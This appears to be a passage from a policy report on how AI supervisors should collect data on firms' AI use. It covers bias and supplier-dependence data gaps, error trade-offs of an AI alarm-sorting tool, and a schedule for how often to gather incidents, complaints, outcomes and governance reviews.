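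Few authorities collect the data that would reveal the less visible risks. In the Cambridge survey, 18% collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and 5% on discrimination or systematic bias. A further 59% had no plans to collect data on bias within two years, although half the authorities ranked bias among the top five risks.

AI could help supervisors handle more data. Fernández and colleagues interviewed officials at a central bank whose AI agent had cut a risk review from a week to less than a day. But a tool that sorts alarms also makes mistakes. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of real ones. With daily checks on 100 firms, it would reduce the 250 false alarms to 25, but the supervisor would also miss one real fault every two years. Staff could reduce that risk by regularly checking a sample of the alarms the tool dismissed.

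### A schedule

Supervisors need to check some things about AI more often than others. The schedule below is for a financial supervisor, but most of it would apply to supervisors in other fields.

| What to collect | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, and major changes to important AI systems | Within days of the event | They are rare, and a quick response can limit harm |
| Complaints, disputed payments by AI agents, and how often customers use each system | Monthly, or weekly for two months after a major change | They can change quickly, and firms can record them automatically |
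| Early outcomes, and expert checks of sampled decisions | Quarterly | Outcomes take time to arrive, and expert checks are expensive |
| Numbers of AI systems, their suppliers and how independently they act | Yearly, with a short count halfway through | They can double in one to two years |
| How firms govern AI, and what holds them back | Every two or three years | Answers change slowly and take a lot of work to collect |

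When reports are event-triggered, firms with nothing to report need to confirm that regularly, as in the proposed US rule on compute. One line every three months would be enough. Developers' notices of large training runs also belong among event-triggered reports, but they should arrive before the run starts and go to whichever authority oversees the developers.

Collecting complaints monthly avoids most of the harm in the first table without the many false alarms of daily checks. Weekly collection is worth the extra work just after a major change, when a new fault is most likely. The supervisor should receive the number of uses with each set of complaints, so that it does not mistake increased use for a worsening service.

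Early outcomes should be grouped by the month of the AI's decision, not the month the outcome arrived. Otherwise a sudden rise in missed payments could reflect an old version of the model that the bank has already replaced. Three months also gives experts time to review enough cases to tell a real change from chance.

The count halfway between yearly surveys is necessary because a yearly survey alone can be too slow. If the number of AI systems doubles every year and the survey takes three months to publish, the latest published count is 58% too low just before the next one comes out. A count every six months with a one-month lag would be at most 33% too low. To keep the lag that short, the supervisor could ask only three or four questions in the halfway count and leave the rest for the yearly survey.

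A supervisor can review governance less often, but should bring a review forward if, for example, a firm has tripled its number of AI systems or replaced its main supplier.

An authority with two or three specialists could not run all of this at once. It could start with event reports and the yearly survey, then ask for monthly figures from the ten firms whose AI systems serve the most customers. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, checking those ten firms every month would produce about one false alarm a year.
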